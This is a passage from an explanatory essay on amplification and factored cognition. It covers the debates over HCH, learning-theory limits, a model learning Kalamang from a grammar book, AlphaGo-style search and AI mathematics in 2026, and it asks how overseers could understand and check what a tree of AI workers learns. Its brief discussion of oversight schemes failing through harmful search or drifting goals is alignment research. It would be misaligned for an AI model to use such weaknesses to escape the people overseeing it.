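Christiano's two reasons were that amplification might turn an exponentially slow method into a practical one, and that people who see only small inputs can still do more than hand-written code. He considered the bank example a failure of competence that a system could probably learn to avoid, not a sign that it was resisting correction. But he agreed that a small core of reasoning could not reliably detect ambiguity, and hoped this ability would grow with amplification. He called the objection reasonable but not decisive.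 Wei Dai hoped Ought would run experiments on it.

### Could one-day workers invent a new method?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posed a related challenge in 2018. Suppose copies of an agent run for one day each, start out knowing only arithmetic, and are clever enough to understand algebra by the end of the day. Yudkowsky asked how any number of these copies could invent Hessian-free optimization.

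Hessian-free optimization trains a neural network using information about how the slope of its error changes. It avoids writing out the Hessian, the full table of second derivatives, which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. Yudkowsky chose this method as his example because he knew of no everyday comparison that would explain it to someone who doesn't know calculus. A second derivative alone is easier to explain, because acceleration is a familiar example.

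He accepted that the agents could operate a Turing machine that ran a much more intelligent program, but they would understand what they were doing no better than a dog trained to work the machine. He called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a person who follows rules for handling Chinese symbols without understanding Chinese. The agents' good intentions would be of little use, because the agents could not tell whether the system was using the method for good or for harm.

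Christiano replied that he wanted to start with weak agents that were not pursuing harmful goals, and combine them in ways that added ability without adding such goals. He said his safety argument did not assume that well-meaning parts always make a well-meaning whole. He agreed that well-meaning workers could still carry out a harmful search for solutions, in which case the scheme would fail. He expected that people who each had little time would eventually reach good enough answers, and proposed testing this on simple tasks where his predictions differed from Yudkowsky's.

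Christiano thought that inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. Models have improved enormously since then, but this doesn't settle the argument, because a current model has already learned calculus in training, whereas Yudkowsky's agents had to work it out starting from arithmetic.

Rafael Harth's *Intuition* gives a reason to expect the agents to fail. Harth argues that all thinking consists mostly of hidden steps, and that people call a result intuitive when they can't explain it afterwards. Knowing that 8 × 5 is 40 and catching a ball both depend on calculations that nobody observes. Harth calls such abilities cognitive primitives, because people can use them but can't break them down. New ones usually come from talent and long experience. A popular estimate, which Harth doubts is literally true, is that mastering a field takes 10,000 hours, or 40,000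 sessions of 15 minutes. An HCH tree could start with an expert, but Harth thinks it could add little to the primitives she already has.

This is a strong argument about what one worker can learn, but a weaker one about what a tree can do. A tree can sometimes replace a missing skill with simpler steps, just as someone who doesn't know 8 × 5 can add five eights. Some skills also need less experience than they seemed to. For example, one page of instructions taught novices to sex chicks from pictures. Amplification can create new primitives between rounds, because a model trained to imitate a team can produce an answer in one step that took the team many, though the steps inside that model are hidden too.

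### Learning by adding up reports

Some kinds of learning split very well. Suppose a company has 1,000 emails that people have already sorted, 400 of them spam, and wants to build a filter. Each email goes to a different worker, who reports whether it is spam and which words from a fixed list it contains. Other workers add up the reports:

| Word | In 400 spam emails | In 600 ordinary emails | Ratio of shares |
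|---|---|---|---|
| "prize" | 80 (20%) | 6 (1%) | 20 |
| "meeting" | 8 (2%) | 120 (20%) | 0.1 |

To judge a new email, a worker starts with the overall odds of spam, 400 to 600, and multiplies them by the ratio for each listed word that appears. If "prize" is the only listed word in the email, the odds of spam are about 13.3 to 1, or a 93% chance. If the email also contains "meeting", the odds fall to 1.33 to 1, or 57%. This is a simple version of naive Bayes, which treats words as independent. If "prize" and "winner" usually appear together, the method counts much the same evidence twice, as MYCIN could.

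No worker has to read more than one of the 1,000 emails or know anything about spam. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) defined a general version of this kind of learning, called the statistical query model. The learner never sees individual examples. It picks a property, such as being spam and containing "prize", and gets an estimate of the share of examples that have it, accurate to within a chosen margin. Kearns found that this was enough to learn practically every class of rules that researchers knew how to learn efficiently.

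Kearns also proved that anything learnable in this way is still learnable when some of the labels are wrong at random, as long as fewer than half are. This is useful for a tree because its workers make mistakes. Suppose each worker gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 10% of the time, and 26% of them answer yes. If p is the share who should have answered yes, then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.26, so p is 20%. The correction doesn't work if many workers misunderstand the question in the same way.

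In *Map-Reduce for Machine Learning on Multicore*, Chu, Kim and colleagues used the same idea to speed up ten learning methods, including naive Bayes and neural networks. Each processor worked on its own part of the data, and the program added up the results. With two processors, the methods ran about 1.9 times as fast on average. In a simulation with 64 processor cores, training a neural network was 54 times as fast.

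*Memory, Communication, and Statistical Queries* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Wager, 2016) proves that short reports and statistical queries are equally powerful when each worker holds one example and can send only a few bits, a number proportional to the logarithm of the example's length. Under these conditions, a manageable number of workers can learn a rule if and only if a learner could find it with a manageable number of statistical queries.

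### A rule that averages don't reveal

Parity is the best-known rule that can't be learned efficiently from statistical queries. A lamp and a row of switches can illustrate it. Only some of the switches are connected to the lamp, which is on when an odd number of the connected switches are up. Each example gives random positions for all the switches and shows whether the lamp is on. The learner must find which switches are connected.

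Suppose there are three switches. The lamp is on when only switches 1 and 2 are up, on when only 2 and 3 are up, and off when all three are up. The first and last examples differ only in switch 3, so switch 3 is connected. Switch 2 can't be, or the lamp would be off in the second example. Switch 1 must then be connected, because the lamp is on in the first example. Someone who has all the examples can solve larger versions by Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations.

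Averages give almost no help. If at least two switches are connected, the lamp is on half the time whether any one switch is up or down. Checking groups of switches doesn't help either unless the group is exactly the connected one, and with 100 switches there are about 10^30 possible groups.

Steinhardt and colleagues derived a lower bound on the number of workers needed when each sees one example. With 1,000 switches and reports of at most 250 bits, the bound is more than 10^23 workers. If each worker can send 1,000 bits, which can describe the position of every switch, a number of workers proportional to the number of switches is enough.

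A chain of workers who pass along a note has a similar problem. Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proved that a learner who sees examples one at a time needs either at least n²/25 bits of memory for n switches or a number of examples that grows exponentially with n. In the chain, the note is the memory. For 1,000 switches, n²/25 is 40,000 bits, or about two pages of text, which a worker could read. For 100,000 switches, it is 50 megabytes, although the answer itself would fit in 12.5 kilobytes.

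However, Raz's proof assumes that the learner can't go back to an example it hasn't stored in memory. In a tree with pointers, the examples stay available outside the workers, and unfinished calculations can too. The tree can then split Gaussian elimination into small steps. One worker finds an example in which switch 1 is up. Other workers combine it with each of the other examples in which switch 1 is up, which removes switch 1 from those equations. The tree then does the same for switch 2. The tree as a whole still uses a lot of memory, but each worker needs at most two examples at a time.

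The ability to write outside the workers matters because rereading alone helps much less. Lyu, Tal and colleagues proved in *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) that a learner who goes through the same examples a fixed number of times still needs either memory proportional to n² or exponentially many examples. Memory proportional to n is enough if the number of passes can grow faster than any fixed power of n, but that many passes would take far too long for a large problem.

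### A tree that learns and workers who understand

A tree of workers can learn something that none of them understand. In Chu and colleagues' method for training a neural network, each processor calculates how small changes to the weights would affect the error on its part of the data. The program adds up these results and adjusts the weights. People arranged in a tree could do the same arithmetic and produce a network that recognizes faces, without any of them knowing how it does so.

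Oversight requires workers who understand what the tree has learned, because checking the arithmetic doesn't show whether the network learned the right thing. Every sum could be correct even if the network had learned to detect snow instead of huskies. The same problem arises in Yudkowsky's challenge, where the workers can run a program but can't judge what it is doing.

People may not need to understand everything. In the discussion of Wei Dai's post, Christiano said that a comprehensible model of the world could still include unexplained patterns, such as one event usually following another. People would have to understand the process that makes the model accurate. The spam table meets this requirement. Nobody needs to know why spammers write "prize", because anyone can see how the word's number got into the table and what the filter does with it. A neural network trained in the usual way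 does not meet it, because training finds whatever patterns reduce the error, and people don't choose them.

Christiano gave about even odds that amplification, if it worked well, would rest on a core of reasoning that people understood explicitly. The alternative was a messy core learned from humans, which would be harder to analyse.

### Learning a language from one book

Translation from a single grammar book is a partial test of whether notes can replace experience. Kalamang is a recently documented language that hardly appears online, so language models could learn little of it in training. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave models a grammar book and other reference material in the prompt and asked them to translate. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) reports that they scored 45.8 out of 100 when translating into Kalamang on chrF, which measures how many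 short sequences of characters a translation shares with a correct one. Gemini 1.5 Pro was later given the whole book and scored 59.1, slightly better than a person who had learned from the same materials.

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) asked which parts of the book were responsible. They separated its translated examples, which included some single words and phrases, from its grammar explanations. The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on chrF++, a version of the measure that also accounts for word order.

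| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The explanations made up about four-fifths of the text but added little to the examples. When the examples came with word-by-word grammatical notes, the score for translation into Kalamang was 33.7, only 0.7 below the score with the whole book. A prompt with 800 tokens of example sentences scored 38.9, better than the whole book.

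The model learned mostly from the book's examples and made little use of its written rules. That helps a tree that only has to translate, because a worker with a small context limit can look up a few examples. It is less encouraging for oversight, because the rules are the part of the book that a person could check a translation against, and nobody could see how the model learned from the examples.

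The form of the rules may be partly to blame, since the book's author wrote it for linguists, not learners. In a test of telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones, a standardized description of the language's grammatical features, such as word order, gave accuracy up to eight percentage points higher than the whole book did. The tests were also small (the translation test used 100 short sentences), and the model dates from 2024.

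In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models the general skill of using reference material. Each prompt contained about 20 to 34 dictionary entries, three or five translated sentences and, where available, two passages from a grammar book. The models practised on 11 languages and language varieties. In one version of the training they learned to reproduce correct translations, and in the other they wrote out their reasoning and received a reward based on the translation's chrF score.

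A small Qwen model that had learned to reproduce translations scored 0.60 on practised varieties of Romansh, a Swiss language, compared with 0.52 for the model trained with rewards. On five new languages, including Kalamang, the order was reversed:

| Training | Average chrF on new languages (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 0.18 |
| Reproducing correct translations | 0.09 |
| Rewards for good translations | 0.27 |

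The results suggest that a worker can learn a general skill in training and get the details of a new language from notes, much as Christiano hoped his overseer would. But 0.27 is a low score, and some of the improvement may come from learning to format answers correctly, since a translation that the scoring program could not read earned no reward.

Larger models have become much better at translating languages with little written material. *M-GATE* (2026) reports that average scores on such languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 over successive releases, and that the best recent models reach about 0.74. But these models may have learned the languages in training, so the scores don't measure how well a model learns a language from a book.

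*SIEVE* (2026) uses the Kalamang book to test a way of moving written knowledge into a model's weights. It breaks a 50,000-token version of the book into units such as groups of word translations, single grammar rules and example sentences. A tree could use similar units as notes. Once the knowledge is in the weights, the model no longer needs the notes, but an overseer can't read the knowledge there.

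### Passing skills from one worker to the next

The simplest memory for a tree is a record of what earlier workers did. Ought proposed reusing a recorded action whenever a new worker would see exactly the same page as an earlier one. This saves work but doesn't help with a new problem.

Written skills can help with new problems of a familiar type. By 2026 several groups had built systems that turned AI agents' successes and failures into instruction packages for later agents. In the study that compared loading such packages with giving them to subagents, Piriyakulkij and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex attempt 87 long tasks three times each. Other models then used the successful attempts to write packages for 64 of the tasks. One package explains how to turn a security scanner's report into a list of records with eight specified fields.

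Agents did better with these packages than with ones written by people, although the two sets differed in too many ways for a fair comparison. The packages are good evidence that an agent can pass on a procedure in writing, but not that it can pass on something like a translator's feel for a language.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues also tested ways of organizing a library of skills. With a small Qwen model, the best arrangement had the main agent choose the skill and a subagent with a fresh context carry it out. The choice of skill depends on the overall task, so it makes sense to leave it to the agent with access to all of that task.

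A written skill is easier to inspect than a trained network, but a mistake in it can affect every worker who uses it. Imitative generalization would test notes by how well people using them predict known cases. An overseer can run a smaller test by giving new cases to fresh workers, some with the notes and some without. If both groups do equally well, the workers didn't need the notes. In Aycock and colleagues' experiment, the book did help, raising the score for translation into Kalamang from 11.0 to 34.4.

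The overseer can also change the notes to see whether the workers follow them. In Kalamang, "bal" means dog and "sor" means fish. If the overseer swaps the two meanings throughout the notes, a worker who relies on them should translate the Kalamang sentence for "the dog ate the fish" as "the fish ate the dog". A worker who still translates it correctly must be using knowledge that isn't in the notes.

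## Insight and search: finding the right subquestion

A written skill helps only a worker who knows when to use it. On some problems nobody knows which skill to use, although every step is easy once someone has chosen the right approach. One example is a puzzle that Srinivasa Ramanujan solved.

### The house-number puzzle

A street has from 50 to 500 houses, numbered in order from 1. The house numbers before house x have the same sum as those after it. How many houses are there, and what is x?

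Ramanujan's friend at Cambridge, P. C. Mahalanobis, put this puzzle to him, and Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction that solved it for streets of every length. He explained that he knew at once the answer was a continued fraction, then asked himself which one, and it came to mind.

The numbers to the left of x add up to x(x − 1)/2, and those to the right add up to n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2. Setting the two equal gives

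x² = n(n + 1)/2.

Multiplying both sides by 8 and adding 1 turns the right-hand side into (2n + 1)², so

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1.

This is a Pell equation, p² − 2q² = 1, with p = 2n + 1 and q = 2x. Dividing it by q² shows that (p/q)² is only slightly more than 2, so p/q must be very close to the square root of 2. The continued fraction of that root supplies such fractions:

√2 = 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …))).

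Cutting it off at successive points gives 1/1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169 and 577/408. Every second fraction, starting with 3/2, solves the equation:

| Fraction p/q | Houses (n) | House x |
|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 17/12 | 8 | 6 |
| 99/70 | 49 | 35 |
| 577/408 | 288 | 204 |

The next solution has 1,681 houses, so the answer is n = 288 and x = 204. The numbers on each side add up to 20,706.

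Anyone who knows school algebra can check these steps one at a time. The hard part is thinking of multiplying by 8, or of looking for fractions close to √2. A tree could solve the puzzle without either idea by giving each of 451 workers one street length n and having them check whether n(n + 1)/2 is a perfect square. But that wouldn't produce the rule for all streets, and it would fail if there were too many possibilities to try.

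### Could HCH match Ramanujan?

In 2019 Christiano proposed a demanding standard for HCH called ascription universality. Roughly, HCH meets it if it knows everything that any given computation knows, so that someone who learned what the computation "believes" would still have no reason to prefer its answer to HCH's. Christiano also assumed that if HCH could simulate a computation with a budget of N steps, it could match what the computation knows with a budget of k × N, for some modest k.

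A critic asked whether HCH could match an AI theorem-prover that reasoned like Ramanujan. Mathematicians have confirmed almost all of the nearly 3,900 results Ramanujan compiled, and the critic accepted that explicit steps are good enough for checking such work. But the critic knew of no later mathematician who had reasoned in Ramanujan's style, and doubted that breaking reasoning into words could reproduce the intuitions behind that style.

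Wei Dai guessed that HCH would have to reverse engineer the theorem-prover, working out how and why it succeeded, and then reason in the same way. That could take far more computation than running the prover. Suppose the prover takes a million steps and k is 100, so HCH has 100 million steps. If the number of steps needed to understand a program grows with the square of its running time, HCH needs a trillion. It might also need new theory, such as an understanding of logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted), before it could see why the prover tries one formula before another.

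Another participant suggested a less ambitious use, in which HCH would flag any computation that it couldn't understand within its budget. This is cautious, but it would flag the Ramanujan-like prover along with any dangerous program. That does little harm in mathematics, because people can check the theorems without understanding where they came from. It would do much more harm with a system that gives good strategic advice, because the advice has no proof to check.

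### How sudden solutions feel, and how often they are right

Someone deciding which part of a tree should get more budget might ask the workers how close they are to an answer. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, tested whether people can judge how close they are. Students worked on algebra exercises and insight problems. In one insight problem, water lilies double in area every 24 hours and cover a lake in 60 days, and the solver must find the day on which they cover half of it (day 59). Every 15 seconds, the students marked on a line from cold to hot how close they felt to the solution. In the last minute before a correct answer, these "warmth" ratings rose gradually for algebra but hardly rose for insight problems.

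The students also predicted which of five unsolved problems they were most likely to solve. The correlation between their predictions and their results was 0.40 for algebra and 0.08 for insight problems. They expected to solve 59% of the insight problems but solved 34%. The share of students who solved a problem was a much better predictor of whether any one of them would, with a correlation of 0.77. For problems that need an insight, an overseer should therefore rely on records of how other workers did, if there are any, before relying on a worker's sense of progress.

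A low warmth rating isn't a good reason to stop a worker, either. In an earlier experiment by Metcalfe, warmth ratings stayed nearly flat before 78% of the correct answers and rose more steadily before wrong ones.

Metcalfe and Wiebe chose their insight problems largely by reputation, and not every later experiment has found the same difference in warmth. *Insight Is Not in the Problem* reports that people can solve both kinds of problem either step by step or with a feeling of insight. Whether a problem needs an insight probably also depends on the solver. The house-number puzzle, for example, is routine for someone who has just studied Pell equations.

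Sudden solutions are right more often than one might expect. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* gave more than 400 people three kinds of word puzzle. In the first, they looked for a word that goes with three others, as "ball" goes with "snow", "base" and "room". They also said whether each answer came by insight or analysis.

| Puzzle | Correct when by insight | Correct when by analysis |
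|---|---|---|
| Linking word | 63% | 38% |
| TriBond | 38% | 19% |
| LocBond | 63% | 34% |

Part of this gap may come from guessing under time pressure. *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* describes a suggestion by Salvi and colleagues that an insight arrives whole or not at all, while people who are analysing a problem can run out of time and submit a half-finished answer, which would lower the scores for analysis.

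*What about False Insights?* found that correct solutions came faster and with a stronger "Aha!" than wrong ones. But wrong solutions could produce the feeling too, and more than a third of the insights were wrong even on the easier puzzles. A tree can therefore use a worker's flash of insight as a suggestion to check first.

### Intuition as a filter on search

Herbert Simon thought much problem solving was search. The solver compares the current state with the goal and makes a move that reduces the difference, which feels like getting warmer. Search works for well-structured problems, where the possible moves are known and there is a definite test for a solution.

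In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Simon discussed an architect designing a house, who starts without a list of possible moves or a complete test of success. The client's wishes bring to mind some features of the house, which raise further questions about its structure or heating. Each of these smaller problems may be well structured, even though the whole is not. Simon described a solver that works on one well-structured problem at a time while a recognition process keeps retrieving relevant knowledge from memory and changing the problem. He warned that a solver working this way can neglect the connections between the smaller problems.

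The workers in a tree can easily divide up a search. The tree has difficulty with recognition, which supplies the options and rules most of them out. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and has 50 options at each step. That makes 50^10, or about 10^17, possible paths. A computer that checked a million paths a second would need about 3,000 years. If someone's intuition reduces the options to three at each step, only 59,049 paths remain, and the same computer can check them in a fraction of a second.

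The reduction is useful only if the right step is usually among the three. If the intuition includes the right step 95% of the time, independently at each step, it will include all the right steps in a ten-step solution about 60% of the time. At 80% per step, that falls to about 11%. An overseer can test the intuition on solved problems by counting how often its three candidates include the step that worked.

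### What AlphaGo showed

AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Go players often have more than 200 legal moves, so AlphaGo used a policy network, a neural network that estimates how promising each move is. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. Its network gives each move a probability P and also estimates the chance of winning. At each step of the search, the program tries the move with the highest value of

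Q + c × P × √N / (1 + m),

where Q is the average result of trying that move so far, m is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries from that position, and c is a constant. With c = 1 and N = 100, an untried move with P = 0.3 gets a bonus of 3, while one with P = 0.001 gets 0.01. The search therefore spends most of its effort on moves that look promising to the network.

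The program can still explore a move that the filter rates as unlikely if the move's results are good enough. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times.

AlphaGo Zero chooses a move after about 1,600 steps of search. It then trains its network to predict the search's choices, which improves the next search. Christiano saw this as a small-scale model of amplification, in which the search plays the part of the team that the AI learns to imitate. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as closely related to this kind of training, except that it uses no external reward.

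Yudkowsky, who had also doubted that one-day workers could invent Hessian-free optimization, thought this exception was crucial. In Go, someone eventually wins, and the result corrects the network. Suppose instead that a network's moves improve slightly the longer it runs, and that engineers repeatedly train a copy to reach the same state in fewer steps. If the original would eventually stop improving, so would the copies, because nothing outside them measures whether they are playing better. Amplification could therefore work only if the people it starts from would become very capable given unlimited time. Christiano agreed that amplification couldn't do better than letting a person think for arbitrarily long, but he expected that to be good enough, as he had with the one-day workers.

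AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, adds that people usually judge a Go program only by how well it plays, without separately asking whether it is trying to do what they want. AlphaGo is therefore good evidence that a machine can learn an intuition for which options to explore, but little evidence about whether amplification keeps a system's goals intact.

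The same training could give a tree better subquestions. A model would propose several, the tree would pursue them, and the model would learn to favour those that led to correct answers. In mathematics, a proof checker can verify which answers are correct, but if the task is to design a transit system, the model might learn only which subquestions workers approve of.

### Asking which question to ask

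A worker who doesn't know how to approach a problem can also delegate that decision. In the house-number puzzle, the first subquestion might be "What is a good way to start?", and another worker might suggest trying small cases. Further workers would find that x is 1, 6 and 35 for the three shortest streets. Someone looking for a pattern might notice that 35 is six times 6, minus 1. The same rule gives six times 35, minus 6, which is 204. A final worker can check that 204 solves the puzzle, and no one has had to think of a continued fraction.

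Questions about which approach to take, sometimes called meta-questions, are useful because the same advice applies to many problems, but the worker who answers them still needs ideas. If one suggestion in 1,000 would work, 3,000 independent suggestions have a 95% chance of including one that does, and workers can find it if each test is quick. If only one in a billion would work, or if each test takes a month, decomposition has moved the original difficulty to a different worker.

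Giving some workers the key idea as a hint can show where the difficulty lies. If they solve the problem and workers without the hint don't, the tree mainly needs better suggestions. If both groups fail, something else is missing. Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba found in 1981 that telling people the supposed key to a puzzle often wasn't enough for them to solve it. In a reply reported by Metcalfe and Wiebe, Robert Sternberg and Janet Davidson pointed out that such puzzles can also require other steps. An overseer should therefore try the hint on problems of the same type with known solutions and see what the workers do with it.

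Meta-questions have another weakness, which a critic raised in a discussion with Rafael Harth. People often contribute useful knowledge that nobody asked for. A programmer may rely on the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac, but when a file path comes up, she remembers that paths are an exception, even though she hadn't planned to look for one. The critic compared a worker in a tree to someone who presents a report at a meeting and then leaves. If a later speaker proposes something the presenter tried last week without success, nobody in the room can point that out.

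Harth agreed that this was a problem but thought it might be solvable. One possibility is to imitate Simon's recognition process by showing each new result to workers who each watch for a particular problem, such as an error with file paths. With a thousand watchers and 10,000 intermediate results, this would require ten million short questions, which is expensive but possible with AI models. However, a watcher who sees only one result can't notice a conflict between two others, and someone still has to decide what to watch for.

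### What AI mathematics showed in 2026

Mathematics became a much better test of these arguments in 2026, as AI systems began to solve research problems in large numbers. In February, OpenAI (2026) reported on its attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research problems, in which people interacted with the models by hand. OpenAI thought at least five of the ten proofs were probably correct, and withdrew its earlier confidence in a sixth. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described new results on problems of substantial interest to specialists. Finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens in total.

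On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it released results on roughly one in eleven. Most of the problems took only a single prompt.

The model received a single prompt, so no person chose the subquestions and it had to find its own approach. Critics of HCH doubted that a tree could reproduce this ability. But the model found its approach as one highly trained worker, and people who read the finished proof can't see why it tried that approach. The manuscripts are therefore strong evidence that models can acquire mathematical intuition through training, but they barely support the idea that short-lived workers could replace that intuition with explicit steps.

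Some of the problems may have needed persistence more than a rare insight. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that experts may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. He expected models to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. He also said that most of the prompt behind one successful OpenAI proof was there to get the model to put in enough effort.

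The release also showed how mistakes spread between manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. The three apparent successes were therefore not independent.

#### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For decades, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can, under a smooth outside force. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. Another model then translated it in 17 hours into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

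People made several of the decisions that a tree would have to make for itself. They gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, so some tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others that it doesn't. After about 100 agents solved a related problem for frictionless fluids, the researchers moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used OpenAI's Codex tool to collect the most useful ideas, and passed these on to the other groups.

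According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof relied heavily on even older work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had produced infinite speeds by combining an endless series of well-behaved layers of flow, but the force needed to drive the combined flow wasn't smooth. The remaining task was to build a similar series with a smooth force, which was still very hard but far narrower than the original question.

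The agents also differed from the workers in Ought's design. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. Each message therefore came from a lot of thinking, by a model more capable than any OpenAI had released. Passing ideas between groups also gave agents useful information they hadn't asked for, which the critic found missing from factored cognition.

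The result shows that a very large team of agents can make a discovery that mathematicians had failed to make for about 90 years. But OpenAI didn't report a run in which a single agent, or a team whose agents couldn't message each other, used the same number of tokens. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much the agents gained by working together and how much by making thousands of attempts.

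#### Formalizing proofs that people already had

Agents have also translated existing proofs into Lean. The main subquestions are known in this case because a published proof already divides the theorem into smaller results. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents did this for Andrew Wiles's proof in 11 days. Each piece of work was a "card" with one theorem, and a shared graph recorded which theorems depended on which others. The final theorem used 29,511 of these theorems. An agent could rely on a proved card without reading its proof.

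DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform, says early attempts without such a graph failed because agents lost track of their own work and repeated one another's. The group has an interest in the platform's success, but its explanation fits the general point that dividing a task well requires a reliable record of what each piece depends on.

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the statement on its card, but not whether the statement is the right one to prove. Other agents therefore usually examined each statement before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones early. The work took expertise beyond knowing the rules of Lean. One agent noticed that a lemma another agent had expected to take days required a theorem estimated in the plan to take months. Another got stuck on one route and found a different one through a little-used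 result about modules. Agents also corrected one another's mistakes without being asked.

Even with a known proof, the agents misjudged their progress. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of one major part would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening.

The company Axiom took on a much longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) says the original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff gave dozens of agents an initial blueprint and directed their work, which the agents finished in 24 days. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) describes the blueprint as 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

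The blueprint didn't work everywhere. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that there was a problem in a published argument for one of the major theorems leading to the classification. According to Huxiu, a key claim in that argument, from 1986, was false. The existing subquestions could no longer lead to the result, so the proof needed new ones. Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification, and filled the gap with a new theorem that drew on Solomon's work from 1976.

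## Judging a whole novel, codebase or plan

When Anthropic's agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, each agent could use a proved theorem without reading its proof, because the theorem's statement contained everything the agent needed. Chapters of a novel have no equivalent statement. Thirty editors could each approve one chapter without noticing that the murderer dines in Paris in one chapter and in Lima in another on the same evening.

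A global property, such as a novel's consistency, a software system's security or a plan's feasibility, belongs to the whole rather than to any single part. Workers can look for problems by checking parts in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. For a novel of thirty chapters, a team would read each chapter 29 times to check all 435 pairs, and 406 times to check all 4,060 groups of three.

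Checking chapters in pairs can miss a contradiction, as with the three statements about the four-sided die. Suppose chapter 3 says that the journey from the village to the capital takes two days. In chapter 11 Anna is in the village on Monday morning, and in chapter 19 she is at a dinner in the capital that same Monday. Any two of these chapters are consistent, but all three together are not.

Sorting the facts by subject takes less work. Some workers list who was where and when, and others check one character at a time. But the travel time is a fact about the road, so the worker checking Anna won't see it unless someone thought to include it.

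### Two correct modules that fail together

Suppose a company requires that people lose access to a file within five seconds of losing the right to open it. One module of its software checks whether a person may open a file. To save time, it reuses each result for ten minutes before checking the database again. Another module removes people's rights and updates the database within a second.

Dana opens the payroll file at 10:00, and the first module stores "yes" as the answer to whether Dana has access. At 10:02 a manager removes that access, and the second module updates the database at once. Dana can still open the file at 10:08 because the stored answer remains valid. One reviewer had correctly confirmed that the first module never uses an answer more than ten minutes old, and another that the second module updates the database promptly. But when the modules work together, a user can keep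 access for almost ten minutes after a manager removes it.

The main remedy is to restate the global property as conditions that workers can check at each boundary between parts. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning, and developed it in the early 1980s to prove things about programs that run side by side. Each module gets a contract that states what it assumes about the others and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. The reviewers then check three things:

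1. Each module keeps its guarantee whenever its assumptions hold.
2. Some other module guarantees each of those assumptions.
3. The guarantees together imply the global property.

For the payroll file, the contracts could allow one second for updating the database and four seconds for keeping a stored answer. If Dana loses access at time t, the database is correct by t + 1, and any older answer expires by t + 5. With the original modules, the same sum is 1 + 600 seconds, which makes the problem easy to see. With contracts, a system of 30 modules and 45 connections needs 30 module reviews, 45 boundary checks and one argument that the contracts are sufficient, so reviewers don't have to examine all 4,060 groups of three modules.

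The method can fail if the contracts leave something out. If the system also creates download links that work for an hour, Dana can still get the file even though every contract about stored answers holds. The method can also fail when contracts are circular. Suppose each of two modules must reply once it receives a message from the other. Both contracts hold even if neither module ever sends anything. Circular contracts are safe when both modules start out correctly and each module's guarantee at one moment depends only on what the other did earlier, because the reviewers can then reason forward one step at a time.

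Plans often have suitable boundary conditions too. If five building teams each need the same crane for ten days in March, each team's schedule is feasible on its own, but together they need 50 days of crane time in a 31-day month. A planner can catch this by requiring that the total bookings for each shared resource fit its capacity. The planner can also require that no task starts before the tasks it depends on have finished.

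Assume-guarantee reasoning works best when the parts affect one another only through known channels, someone can derive the global property from local conditions, and the contracts are short. Some tasks can't have short contracts, and communication bounds explain precisely why.

### Style, suspense and deliberate contradictions

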